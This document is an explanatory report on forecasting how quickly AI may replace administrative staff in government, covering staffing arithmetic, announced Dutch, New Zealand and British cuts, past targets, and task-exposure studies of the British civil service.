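# Forecasting how fast AI will substitute for public-sector administrative labour

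## What does it mean for AI to substitute for administrative staff in government?

Administrative labour in government is work that consists mainly of handling information, such as deciding benefit claims, examining tax returns, keeping records, answering enquiries, and drafting and checking documents. AI systems, above all large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, can take on parts of this work, and several governments, including the Dutch government, have announced staff reductions that they expect AI to make possible. Substitution in the strict sense is a fall in the staff hours that a case takes, at unchanged quality, because AI does part of the work. This differs from a smaller payroll, since payrolls shrink for many other reasons and can hold steady while substitution is well under way.

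### Who does the work

The United States federal government had 2,017,021 civilian employees in September 2026, according to *Workforce Size & Composition* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM was still waiting for some Department of War records for that month. Its count excludes the Postal Service and the main intelligence agencies, as OPM's *Data Sources* explains. USAFacts' *How many civilian jobs are in the federal government?* includes postal workers and puts the total for the same month at about 2.68 million jobs. A forecast of "federal jobs" that does not specify which total it uses can be off by a third from this difference alone.

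Counting white-collar workers overstates the amount of administrative labour in government. White-collar occupations made up 92.1% of the federal workforce at the end of 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026), but that category includes nurses, the largest federal occupation, with more than 106,000 people. Counts of narrower occupations, such as tax examiners and contact representatives, who explain rules and benefits to the public, come closer to measuring administrative labour.

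The United Kingdom's civil service employed 557,000 people in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Public sector employment, UK* (2026). That is under a tenth of the 6.21 million people who work in the public sector, because teachers, police officers, health service staff and council employees are not civil servants. A council clerk may do much the same work as a ministry clerk and still fall outside the figure. The largest group in the civil service is "operational delivery", the staff who run services, which had 303,765 members in March 2025, or 55% of the total, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser*. Not all of them do administrative work. The Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers* links the group's growth since 2016 to frontline departments such as the Ministry of Justice, which employs tens of thousands of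 prison officers. Claims work is probably most concentrated in the Department for Work and Pensions, which has over 86,000 staff. In 2025, 76.4% of its employees were at or below executive officer, a junior grade one step above the clerical ones, as Markson (2025) reported in *Civil Service Statistics*.

### How budgets and workload set staff numbers

A legislature or finance ministry sets an agency's budget, and the agency works out how many staff it can pay for. In the US, for example, Congress caps what the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, may spend each year on running itself. SSA's *FY27 Limitation on Administrative Expenses* gives the draft wording for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), which allows "not more than $14,692,978,000" from the trust funds, plus some fee income.

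SSA justifies its budget request by its workload, meaning the number of claims, calls and other units of work it must handle in a year. Its *FY27 President's Budget Overview* projects that the money will cut the backlog of first-time disability claims from 815,000 to 600,000, the average wait for a decision from 180 days to 140, and the time to answer phone calls from six minutes to three.

Two features of this process matter for forecasting. First, it is slow. Work on a federal budget begins about a year and a half before the fiscal year does, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A saving that an agency first measures in early 2027 would ordinarily reach the budget for the year that starts in October 2028. Second, budgets can be cut without any estimate of the work affected. The British government plans to cut departments' administration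 budgets by 16% in real terms over the three years to March 2029, and expects a good part of the saving to come from reducing staff numbers, according to *Chart of the week* (2026) from the accountancy body ICAEW.

Workload also changes for reasons other than AI. Americans filed 7% fewer disability claims in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, though the administration had not formally changed the eligibility rules, according to an Urban Institute analysis reported by Fortune (2026). A drop in claims reduces the staff hours an agency needs, whether or not it uses AI.

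### One claim, four different measurements

Task exposure, adoption, time saved and posts removed do not necessarily follow from one another, though people who argue about AI and government jobs often assume they do. A single disability claim is enough to show the difference. An official checks the applicant's identity and earnings, requests and reads medical records, makes a decision, writes the letter and updates the file, and takes a few telephone calls during the process.

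Task exposure is the estimated share of a task, job or workforce that current AI could perform, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. For example, as soon as a developer releases a model that can reliably summarise medical files, the task of reading those files becomes exposed in every benefits office, even those that keep their files on paper.

Adoption is the actual use of AI in an agency's daily work, and it lags. Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses that 41 federal agencies reported for 2025, five times the number for 2023. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported deployment stage were at the pilot stage or earlier. Seventeen of SSA's entries supported service delivery or benefits processing. The agencies compile these inventories themselves, and one entry may cover a national system or a trial in a single office, so even a rising count is a poor guide to how many claims agencies process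 with AI.

Suppose the official does get the tool. It produces a summary in seconds, but she still reads the whole file because her name goes on the decision. Adoption has risen, but the hours per claim have not changed. Or the tool saves her eighteen minutes, but the claim still waits weeks for a hospital to send records, so the applicant notices no difference. A shorter wait also doesn't prove that staff are doing less work. In SSA's plan, both the queue and the wait shrink. Dividing the queue by the wait gives roughly 4,500 claims leaving the queue each day in 2026 and 4,300 in 2027. The planned reduction in the wait could therefore come entirely from a shorter queue, with every claim taking as many staff hours as before.

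Saving staff time does not necessarily eliminate posts. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has requested $2.7 million for software that helps draft hearing decisions. According to the SSA overview, the software is meant to shorten processing times and increase the number of decisions. The same request projects higher productivity across the agency. Yet staff numbers rise from 51,205 full-time equivalents in 2026 to 51,820 in 2027, according to SSA's *FY27 Budget Summary Table and Other Key Tables*, while lower overtime and leave payouts reduce total paid time by about 1%. Most of the expected gain goes to applicants as better service, and a little goes to reducing paid time.

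### The staffing identity

The arithmetic that connects these quantities is simple:

**staff needed = sum over types of work of (cases per year × staff hours per case) ÷ productive hours per FTE per year**

A full-time equivalent (FTE) counts part-time staff as fractions of a full-time post. Productive hours are the paid hours left after leave, public holidays, sickness, training and meetings. The US federal paid year is 2,080 hours, or 26 two-week pay periods of 80 hours each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources*. A plausible round figure for productive hours is 1,500 a year. Dividing a workload by paid hours instead of productive hours would understate the staff needed by more than a quarter.

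An office that receives 1,000,000 claims a year and spends 1.5 staff hours on each needs 1.5 million hours of work, or 1,000 staff. If AI saves 18 minutes a claim and quality does not fall, each claim takes 1.2 hours and the office needs 800 staff.

| What changes | Claims per year | Hours per claim | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| AI saves 18 minutes a claim | 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 800 |
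| AI saves 18 minutes, claims rise by a quarter | 1,250,000 | 1.2 | 1,000 |
| Claims fall by 7%, no AI | 930,000 | 1.5 | 930 |

If claims grow by a fraction g and hours per claim fall by a fraction s, the number of staff needed changes by a factor of (1 + g)(1 − s). A 25% rise in claims therefore cancels out a 20% cut in hours per claim.

The percentage saving is usually smaller once all of an office's work is counted. If the same office also handles 100,000 appeals at six hours each, and AI doesn't reduce that time, it needs another 400 staff. Its total then falls from 1,400 to 1,200, so a 20% saving on claims is a 14% saving for the whole office.

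### Substitution and budget cuts

The identity gives the staff that the work requires, which may differ from the staff an agency has. A budget cut is a fall in staff that someone orders for financial or political reasons, whether or not the work needs fewer hours. Suppose a minister takes the same office's claims staff from 1,000 to 800 with no change in how long a claim takes. On the personnel tables the result is identical to the AI case above. But 800 people supply 1.2 million hours, enough for 800,000 claims, and the missing hours have to show up somewhere:

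- The backlog grows by 200,000 claims a year.
- Officials get through a claim in 1.2 hours by skipping checks, and errors rise.
- Each of them works 375 unpaid hours a year.
- The office drops some other task, such as reviewing old awards, and moves those staff to claims.

Sometimes an agency makes up for lost staff hours by paying for more overtime. In the SSA tables, full-time equivalents fall by 5.3% between fiscal 2025 and 2026, but overtime and leave payouts rise so much that total paid time falls by only 2.4%. The wider federal cuts that began in 2025 (a net loss of 258,108 employees by September 2026, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes*) had similar effects in some places. A Brookings analysis, summarised in Protect Democracy's *The Civil Service Archive*, blamed staff cuts and instability at the tax agency for slower processing and worse telephone service in the 2026 filing season.

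Most staff reductions are likely to combine substitution with budget cuts. If AI cuts the time per claim to 1.35 hours and the minister still removes 200 posts, the work needs 900 people but only 800 remain. Half of the reduction is substitution and half is a budget cut, and the backlog grows by about 111,000 claims a year. This calculation depends heavily on quality staying unchanged. If an agency publishes staff numbers without error rates, waiting times and backlogs, outsiders cannot tell how much of a reduction is substitution.

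### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast must first choose which staff to count, and job grades are a poor guide. The two most junior grades fell from 37.9% of the British civil service in 2016 to 24.5% in 2026, according to Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*. Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government, whom Markson quotes, finds clear evidence of automation in some departments, but he thinks the major cause is grade inflation, with departments promoting people early or advertising jobs at higher grades to make up for eroded pay. Counting only permanent staff can also mislead. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found in OPM's data that 821 of the 822 tax examiners the US government hired between January and August 2026 were temporary or fixed-term.

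A forecast also needs to specify which employers it covers. State governments employ the people who make the first decision on most American disability claims, although the Social Security Administration (SSA) pays their salaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). They account for about 12,600 work-years in fiscal 2026, on top of SSA's own 54,600, and software that reads medical files would affect them first. The usual federal counts, including the one in the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, leave out contractors. This omission may become more important, since contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which Brookings had development details. Agencies may end up buying from contractors some of the labour that leaves their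 payrolls.

Headcount (the number of people employed) and full-time equivalent (FTE) staffing can move in opposite directions. The British civil service's headcount fell in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in five years, according to the ONS. Its FTE staffing, the Institute for Government's measure, had also fallen slightly in 2022 and 2024, and stood at 523,185 in June 2026.

A forecast also needs a date and a named data series that will still exist on that date. For Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026) recommends the ONS quarterly count over its own annual census for measuring change. The choice is less secure for the United States. Heckman's *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess 'extent' of information* (2026) reported on 1 December that OPM had taken two of its workforce dashboards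 offline while it reviewed the underlying data.

A forecaster might ask how many FTE civil servants, excluding contractors, the Department for Work and Pensions will have in the ONS count for June 2030. The answer would show whether a staffing forecast was right. To learn how much of the change in staffing was substitution, the forecaster would also need the department's hours per claim, error rate and backlog at the start and end of the period.

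## What have governments promised or forecast so far?

Most official figures that link job cuts to AI are targets that governments have committed to reaching. Some are savings estimates, which convert a planned budget cut into a number of posts, and hardly any are forecasts. The Netherlands and New Zealand published the two most specific figures in 2026, and in both countries ministers announced the figure before explaining what AI would contribute to it.

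### The Dutch plan

On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg, the Dutch state secretary in charge of government efficiency, wrote to parliament that central government should lose 25,000 full-time posts by 2035. The savings should start at €900 million in 2027 and reach €3.5 billion a year from 2035 (Stan, 2026, *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI*). Police, defence and the courts are exempt (EenVandaag, 2026, *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?*).

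Journalists disagree about what share of staff a cut of 25,000 represents. Joop's *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid* put it at one job in five, while Kram and Box (2026), in the critical newsletter *Waarom bezuinigingen op ambtenaren veel geld kosten*, put it at 11% of the staff covered. The government counted 157,019 FTE in central government at the end of 2024, according to a letter in the papers of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. That number grew by 2% in 2025, according to a later letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publication service. The total is therefore about 160,000, and the cut is 15.6% of it. The figure of 168,000 officials in Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026) is probably headcount, and gives 15%. The 11% implies a base of about 227,000, so Kram and Box presumably include public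 bodies that the other counts leave out.

Over the nine years from 2027 to 2035, a 15.6% cut works out at 1.9% a year and a 15% cut at 1.8%, or about 2,800 posts a year. But the cuts may not be spread evenly. An earlier cabinet that cut staff from 2007 asked for an eighth of the reduction in each of the first two years, a quarter in the third and half in the fourth, according to a progress report on berthub.eu, an archive of parliamentary papers. If Van der Burg phased his cut the same way, only about 6,250 posts would have gone by the middle of 2031, and the last two years or so would need cuts of nearly 4% a year. A small fall by 2030 would therefore be weak evidence of whether the target was in reach.

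It is unclear how the government arrived at 25,000. EenVandaag found no specific savings in Van der Burg's letter, and he declined to name the departments he had in mind. Tom Lash, who covers government for the news site De Correspondent, complained in NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* that the cabinet was taking the money away first and looking for efficiencies afterwards. To save €3.5 billion through job cuts alone, the government would have to save €140,000 a post. A telephone agent at the tax office costs about €59,000 a year, by Kram and Box's figures. Policy staff earn more, but the payroll of 25,000 officials is unlikely to reach €3.5 billion. The rest would have to come from measures such as selling buildings, standardising IT and buying jointly, which Stan lists as part of the plan. Kram and Box add that the €3.5 billion includes cuts ordered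 by the previous cabinet. The 25,000 is best read as a savings estimate that ministers have since adopted as a target.

The cabinet has not yet put a figure on AI's share, and will set out its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027. Monterie (2026) reports in *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* that Van der Burg wants AI and chatbots to take over administrative steps and contact with the public on a large scale, but warned parliament that AI is no miracle cure. According to Dagblad010, he told the newspaper AD that the big gain should come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions. Darroch (2026) reports in *Van der Burg plans to use more AI* that he also conceded the government would have to do some things "less or not at all". Posts that disappear because the state drops a task are budget cuts rather than substitution by AI.

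The closest thing to a figure for AI's contribution comes from a set of non-binding motions in which parliament asked the cabinet to use AI to raise government productivity by 20%. If the workload stayed constant, a 20% rise in output per hour would reduce the staff needed by a sixth, or about 26,700 of 160,000. AI alone would then more than cover the target of 25,000 if the government turned the whole gain into job cuts. However, no published calculation connects the motions to that target, and Van der Burg is clearly not counting on AI to meet all of it.

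A chatbot could provide only a small part of the savings planned for the tax office. According to Kram and Box, the office must manage with €600 million less from 2031, a reduction of 18% on 2026. Van der Burg has suggested replacing some of its telephone lines with a chatbot, but the customer contact department has only 2,133 staff. At €59,000 each, removing all of them would save about €126 million, a fifth of what is needed. Most of the saving therefore has to come from assessment and audit work, where errors cost the state revenue. Kram and Box conclude that the office will have to check fewer tax returns, but it might not if digital systems can check many returns with fewer people, as Van der Burg told EenVandaag he expects.

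The obvious test of the plan is whether central government has more than about 135,000 FTE at the end of 2035. But the cabinet could meet its savings target and fail that test, or miss the target and pass. For instance, ministries must use fewer contractors, and one way to do so is to hire them as civil servants. The previous government told the lower house in a letter that this can raise the FTE count (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The present cabinet has no majority in parliament, and voters will elect at least two new parliaments before 2035.

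### New Zealand and the United Kingdom

In May 2026 Finance Minister Nicola Willis announced that New Zealand's core public service would shrink by about 9,000 posts, or 14%, to 55,000 by 2029, saving NZ$2.4 billion. Teachers, doctors and the military are exempt (Ofonagoro, 2026, *New Zealand Plans to Cut 9,000 Public Sector Jobs*). The plan cuts fewer posts than the Dutch one, but at 4.9% a year over three years, it is more than twice as fast.

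New Zealand's target of 55,000 public servants probably came from the desired size of the state rather than an estimate of the hours AI would save. Public servants make up 1.2% of the country's 5.3 million people, and the government wants to cut that to 1%. One percent of the current population is 53,000, and 55,000 would be 1% of 5.5 million. Willis pressed agencies to adopt AI faster, but Ofonagoro found that officials had yet to explain how they would use it. Anyone can check in 2029 whether the total has fallen to 55,000.

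The budget cuts behind the plan began with an immediate 2% cut for agencies, but the 5% cuts in the following two years depended on the government winning the November 2026 election. Forecasters should therefore start from the budgets of the government formed after that vote and treat the May figure as one party's programme.

Britain's binding target is the 16% real-terms cut to departments' administration budgets by March 2029, described in the previous section, or 5.6% a year. These budgets leave out the direct cost of front-line services, so they exclude much of the benefit-processing workforce. A department could also meet its limit by cutting consultants or office space, in which case its staff numbers would not show whether it had succeeded. In October 2026 the Treasury set out £16 billion of efficiencies and savings that included scattered mentions of AI but no figure for it, according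 to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* responded that "ambitious budget announcements need to be backed up".

Two British opposition parties promise larger cuts. The Conservatives would reverse the past decade's growth in staffing, which was more than a third, and so remove at least a quarter of today's posts. Reform UK has pledged an even larger cut.

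Some governments are buying AI without promising a smaller payroll. France is giving a conversational assistant to all its public-sector workers, but its government has said it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants.

### What happened to earlier targets

The planned rates are easier to judge beside what staff numbers have actually done.

| Country and period | Change | Rate per year |
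|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, plan for 2027–2035 | 25,000 fewer of 160,000 FTE | −1.9% |
| New Zealand, plan for 2026–2029 | 9,000 fewer of 64,000 posts | −4.9% |
| UK, administration budgets to March 2029 | 16% less money, in real terms | −5.6% |
| Netherlands, actual, 2007–2010 | 5,267 fewer of 149,138 FTE | −0.9% |
| Netherlands, actual, 2018–2025 | 41% more staff | +5.0% |
| UK, actual, past decade | over a third more staff | about +3% |

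The Dutch cut of 2007 to 2010 is the most encouraging precedent, because the government was on schedule. By the end of 2010 ministries had cut 11,489 posts, according to a progress report in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. They had also added 6,222 posts for new priorities, 54 for every 100 cut. The rules allowed for so many new posts that the ceiling at the end of 2010, 149,643 FTE, was about 500 above the starting number, so the cabinet could have met its target while employing more people than before. The 25,000 in the new Dutch plan is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether it is net of new posts.

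The 2007 programme also targeted different staff. It asked for cuts of 5 to 10% over four years from delivery agencies, which pay benefits and collect taxes, compared with 20% for policy staff and 20 to 30% for support staff. Under the new plan, a large part of the savings lies with the delivery agencies, according to Van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*. Most administrative labour is in those agencies, so the new plan is far more directly relevant to substitution than the old one.

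A plan from about 2013, published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, estimated that the service would shrink by 8 to 12% from about 150,000 FTE, not counting any additions politicians wanted. EenVandaag, which apparently used a narrower count, put staff numbers between 115,000 and 125,000 from 2000 to 2018. That range is just wide enough to contain an 8% fall, but not a 12% fall.

Staff numbers rose by 41% in seven years. The previous cabinet promised to more than reverse the increase at the ministries, while sparing delivery agencies, and set a savings target rising to €1 billion. The savings only began in 2025, so the policy should not be blamed for the 6.2% growth in 2024. The service still grew by 3,934 FTE in the first half of 2025, according to a question to the minister on 1848, a site that collects parliamentary documents. That is slightly more than the 2% growth reported for the whole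 year. If the two figures cover the same organisations, growth had stopped by the second half of 2025, which is the best sign so far that the budget limits are having an effect. The planned 2035 level of 135,000 would still be about a fifth above the 2018 level.

Britain's record is similar. The civil service shrank by about a fifth between 2010 and 2016, under austerity, and later more than regained those posts. In May 2022 Boris Johnson's government announced that it would cut 91,000 posts within three years, but Rishi Sunak's government dropped the target that autumn. The more recent promises that mention AI have had little time to take effect. The consultant Rodina (2026) writes in *Replacing jobs with AI. Does it work?* that ministers tied AI to headcount reduction in 2024 and that the service was 1.2% larger by December 2025. She gives no sources, but ONS figures also show headcount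 rising until the spring of 2026.

### Why ministers expect a different result

Van der Burg conceded to parliament that earlier digitalisation projects often led to more staff, extra tasks and more spending on outside IT workers, according to Monterie. Part of his answer is to replace each ministry's separate systems with one digital infrastructure for the whole of central government, with a new digital service to enforce common standards. He also wants to invest before saving, and he argues that the state should stop competing with other employers for scarce workers. That last argument gives a reason to want fewer officials but doesn't show that the work will need fewer.

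In a parliamentary debate on 3 November, André Flach of the small Christian party SGP asked the governing VVD why it was confident this time. Its spokesman, Arend Kisteman, pointed to the hard target, according to Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026). Flach replied that naming a number achieves nothing by itself. His argument is the stronger one, since the 2007 and 2013 plans also had numbers. Renilde Huizenga of D66, another governing party, defended the plan by saying that simpler processes would make room for the "human touch". But if officials spend the time they save on citizens, that time can't be used to cut posts.

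Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, told EenVandaag that the cabinet should find out which staff it had added in the past six years, why, and with what result before choosing a number. He also doubts that the rules will get simpler, because politicians keep adding new ones on climate, defence and security. De Volkskrant, as quoted by Joop, similarly argued that MPs ask ministers to add tasks more often than to drop them. These objections concern workload and would hold even if AI performed as Van der Burg hopes.

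The Straits Times quoted Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, as saying that more hiring had followed earlier cuts in the Dutch civil service, and that AI could reduce staff but also create new needs when people use AI agents to file complaints in bulk. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and his colleagues found some early evidence of this added work, documenting 84 cases in 11 countries of AI-assisted surges in complaints, court claims and other requests. These cases don't measure how much total workload has risen, but even slow growth would make the Dutch target much harder to reach. With a constant workload, hours per case must fall by 15.6% for substitution alone to deliver the cut. If workload grows by 1% a year until 2035, they must fall by 23%, and at 2% a year by 29%.

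## How much government work could AI do, and what do exposure estimates leave out?

For AI alone to deliver the Dutch cut, the hours officials spend on each case must fall by 16% to 29%, depending on how fast the workload grows. Several estimates put the share of government work that AI could perform above 35%, which is more than the required reduction. But these estimates measure task exposure, and a job that is 36% exposed will not necessarily take 36% fewer hours.

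### How an exposure score is made

To estimate a job's exposure to AI, researchers list its tasks, have people or AI models rate how much of each task AI could do, and average the ratings, weighting each task by its share of the working week. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) did this for most of the British civil service in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. Their appendix works through one job advert, for a middle-ranking post in a team that analyses data about government staff.

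Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, read the advert and listed six tasks. Sonnet and seven other models then rated the share of each task's content that current AI systems could perform, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A rating of 0.3 or 0.4 means AI can write a first draft but a person still does the core reasoning. At 0.7 or 0.8, AI produces the substance and a person reviews it. Each task's score is the mean of the eight ratings. Adverts rarely give the hours for each task, so the researchers assumed that employers list the most time-consuming duties first, and gave each task three-quarters of the hours of the task above it.

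| Task | Mean rating | Hours per week | Rating × share of week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting on staffing issues | 0.68 | 11.25 | 0.207 |
| Engaging with stakeholders | 0.28 | 8.44 | 0.064 |
| Coordinating with the team's customers | 0.31 | 6.33 | 0.053 |
| Communicating with senior leaders | 0.26 | 4.75 | 0.033 |
| Gathering requirements for automated tools | 0.45 | 3.56 | 0.043 |
| Designing and building automated tools | 0.63 | 2.67 | 0.045 |

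The last column adds up to about 0.44, so the job counts as 44% exposed, and reporting accounts for almost half of that. The total depends somewhat on the guess about hours. It would be 43% if all six tasks took equal time, and 49% if each task took half as many hours as the one before it.

### Earlier scores

The older methods scored occupations instead of individual jobs. One of the best known, which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, linked what AI can do to the abilities each occupation requires. They standardised their scores for 774 occupations to an average of zero, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Such scores can rank a records clerk against an economist, but they don't measure what share of either job AI could do.

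Exposure scores can also mislead a forecaster about clerks. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, applied the Felten scores to United States federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. Because each occupation's score stays fixed, an agency's exposure changes only when its mix of staff changes. They found that the share of routine posts (administrative, clerical and blue-collar) tended to fall in agencies whose exposure rose, so an agency that sheds clerks and hires analysts usually becomes more exposed on this measure. They say the pattern reflects who the agencies employed and does not show any effect of AI.

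*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), a paper led by a team at OpenAI, produced the most influential exposure scores. It uses O\*NET, a United States Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For each task, people and a language model judged whether access to a language model would cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality. The paper's preferred measure gives a task 1 if the language model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

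This threshold makes the scores hard to convert into hours. A task on which AI saves 40% of the time scores 0, while tasks with savings of 50% and 95% get the same score. If 60% of an office's work scored 1, the saving could be anywhere from 30% of its hours to well over half. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that the scores describe the language models of early 2023 and American occupations. The authors stated these limits in their paper, but people who reuse the scores often leave them out.

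Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, took a third approach. They scored tasks from ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, which they anchored with worker surveys and expert panels.

Standard lists like O\*NET and ISCO-08 give everyone with the same job title the same tasks. Ledingham and colleagues tested how much this matters. For economists, the average exposure score was 0.61 for tasks on the international list and 0.53 for those on the American list, but only 0.39 for the 2,818 British civil service job adverts. The gaps were much smaller for lawyers and human resources managers. A score based on a standard list could therefore be far off for some government professions and about right for others.

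### The British civil service, advert by advert

Ledingham and colleagues analysed 283,484 vacancies that the British civil service advertised between February 2018 and May 2026. Sonnet extracted 2.7 million tasks from the adverts, and all eight models rated every task. They then reweighted the adverts to match the actual workforce by department, grade and profession. The reweighted data cover 83 departments and agencies with 491,710 FTE staff, 94% of the service. Average exposure is 36.3%.

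The researchers found that 65.3% of the variance in task scores, a measure of how far they spread around that average, comes from differences between tasks within the same job, and the other 34.7% from differences between jobs. Profession and grade together explain only 4.0% of the total variance, and adding the department raises this to 13.4%. Knowing that someone is an executive officer in operational delivery therefore helps very little in predicting how much of their work AI could do.

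Exposure hardly differs by seniority. Average exposure ranges from 0.30 to 0.37 across grades, compared with 0.29 to 0.45 across departments and 0.31 to 0.48 across professions.

The British government's own modelling found the opposite. AI could do 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the lowest grade, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*, while senior civil servants spend none of their time on routine tasks. The results probably differ because the government counted routine work, whereas Ledingham and colleagues also counted drafting, analysis and summarising, which senior staff do a lot of. For a forecast, Ledingham and colleagues' newer approach is more realistic about what language models can do. But senior posts may still be harder to remove than junior ones, because exposure estimates don't account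 for who has to answer for a decision.

### What the £7.5 billion means

Multiplying each job's salary by its exposure and adding up the results gives £7.5 billion a year, out of a salary bill of £21.1 billion. The researchers call this the scale of technically exposed work and say it is not a savings figure. The job in the worked example has an average salary of £47,770, so its exposed 44% is worth about £21,200, but someone still has to do the other 56% of the work. The department saves money only if it gives that work to someone else or makes the post part-time.

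How easily it could do that depends on how the exposed work is spread across the job. Ledingham and colleagues therefore sorted jobs into four categories based on average exposure and how much exposure varies between a job's tasks.

| Category | Exposure of the job's tasks | FTE | Average exposure | Salary bill | Exposed salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | High and even | 30,730 | 0.484 | £1.23bn | £0.60bn |
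| Augmentation | High on average, uneven | 92,197 | 0.473 | £3.34bn | £1.58bn |
| Concentrated | Lower on average, a few tasks high | 92,053 | 0.346 | £3.59bn | £1.24bn |
| Insulated | Lower and even | 276,730 | 0.319 | £12.91bn | £4.12bn |

Displacement jobs offer the strongest case for substitution, because they contain few low-exposure tasks around which to rebuild the job. But the figure of 30,730 FTE results from how the researchers defined the category and is not an estimate of replaceable posts. They took the quarter of the workforce with the highest average exposure, then the quarter of that group with the least variation between tasks, which gives 6.25% of 491,710 FTE. The figure would be the same if AI could do twice or half as much of every job. Other cut-offs they tried put between 1% and 25% of the workforce, or roughly 5,000 to 123,000 FTE, in this category. They describe the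 four categories as one illustrative way of dividing the workforce.

Because of this rule, the category also can't measure substitution over time. Unless someone holds the thresholds at their 2026 values, it will contain 6.25% of staff every year, however good AI becomes.

Even in the displacement category, the average job is only 48% exposed, so by the models' ratings more than half of its work still needs a person. If the civil service left all of these posts empty as people departed, it would save £1.23 billion in salaries, or 5.8% of the total bill, but other staff or new systems would have to do the unexposed work. More than half of the £7.5 billion belongs to insulated jobs, where the researchers expect little change beyond general-purpose assistants. The exposed time in these jobs is scattered in small amounts over 276,730 FTE, which makes it the hardest kind to turn into fewer posts.

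### What a redesigned job looks like

Exposure scores also don't measure what officials would do with the time AI frees up. To explore this, the researchers had Sonnet redesign 10,000 augmentation jobs without seeing the exposure scores. Sonnet could replace any task with exactly one new task that would make the official more productive, and then propose extra work to fill any spare hours.

In the worked example, Sonnet replaced 11.25 hours a week of reporting with about 3.6 hours of checking and interpreting AI-written reports. It then filled nearly all of the 7.7 spare hours with four new tasks, including a weekly data-quality audit. Across all 10,000 jobs, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, while assurance (audits, quality checks and compliance) rose slightly more, from 8.7% to 14.5%. About two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involve reviewing AI output.

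Before Sonnet added the extra work, the swaps had freed an average of 2.7 hours a week in roughly half of the jobs. Averaged over all 10,000 jobs, that is about 1.4 hours, or less than 4% of a 37-hour week, even though the jobs' average exposure was above 45%. The study's design partly explains the gap. The researchers told Sonnet that most jobs need little or no redesign, and the one-for-one swaps ruled out dropping a task without replacing it.

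The results also depend on the model. In a small pilot with 100 adverts, in which the models could see the scores, Sonnet's new tasks scored 0.16 lower than the ones they replaced, but the difference almost disappeared with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. No managers or postholders checked the redesigns. The rise in assurance is plausible, since someone has to answer for public decisions, but the estimated size of the shift depends on one model's judgement.

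A further exercise covered 80 whole teams with 1,256 posts in total. The researchers removed one post from each team by design, so the headline 6.4% fall in headcount was an input to the exercise and is not evidence that AI would allow a cut of that size.

The model, Claude Opus 5.5, decided which post to remove, which other tasks to automate and how to regroup the rest. It mostly justified its choices by citing a role's lack of decision-making authority and its overlap with colleagues' duties. Junior posts fell by 13.6% and middle-grade posts by 6.7%, while senior posts rose by 1.5% because the model never removed one and upgraded a few positions. The number of distinct roles fell from 603 to 496 as the model merged similar ones. Junior staff held 21% of the posts but accounted for 45% of the net loss, even though exposure hardly differs by grade across the civil service.

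The hours are more informative for a forecast. The removed posts accounted for about 5.1% of the teams' hours, and the model estimated that AI could take over another 9.2%, for a total of 14.3%. As instructed, the model then looked for new work, which filled nearly all of the spare capacity. Even before that new work is counted, the 14.3% is just short of the 15.6% that the Dutch plan needs if the workload stays constant.

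It is also likely to be too high for a whole civil service. The researchers chose teams from the most exposed parts of government. Their results leave out 26 of the 106 teams they started with, mostly because the cut left too little slack to reorganise the work or the remaining work did not fit. But the exercise used 2026 AI, and the Dutch plan runs to 2035.

### How far to trust the scores

The eight models rank the tasks similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean identical rankings), but they differ more on the level of exposure. Average ratings range from 0.27 for Sonnet to 0.44 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3. If ratings for the whole workforce differ in the same proportion, the £7.5 billion figure would be about £5.3 billion using only Sonnet's ratings and £8.4 billion using only Llama's or Qwen's.

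The models disagreed most on junior clerical work, the work that matters most here. Of the tasks on which they differed most, 82% were in administrative officer jobs, the second-lowest grade. One such task was photocopying and scanning documents. Four models rated it between 0 and 0.1, because someone has to handle the paper, and the other four rated it between 0.6 and 1. The average, 0.44, is not close to any of the eight ratings. The right answer depends on whether the office still receives paper, but the models had only the text of the advert.

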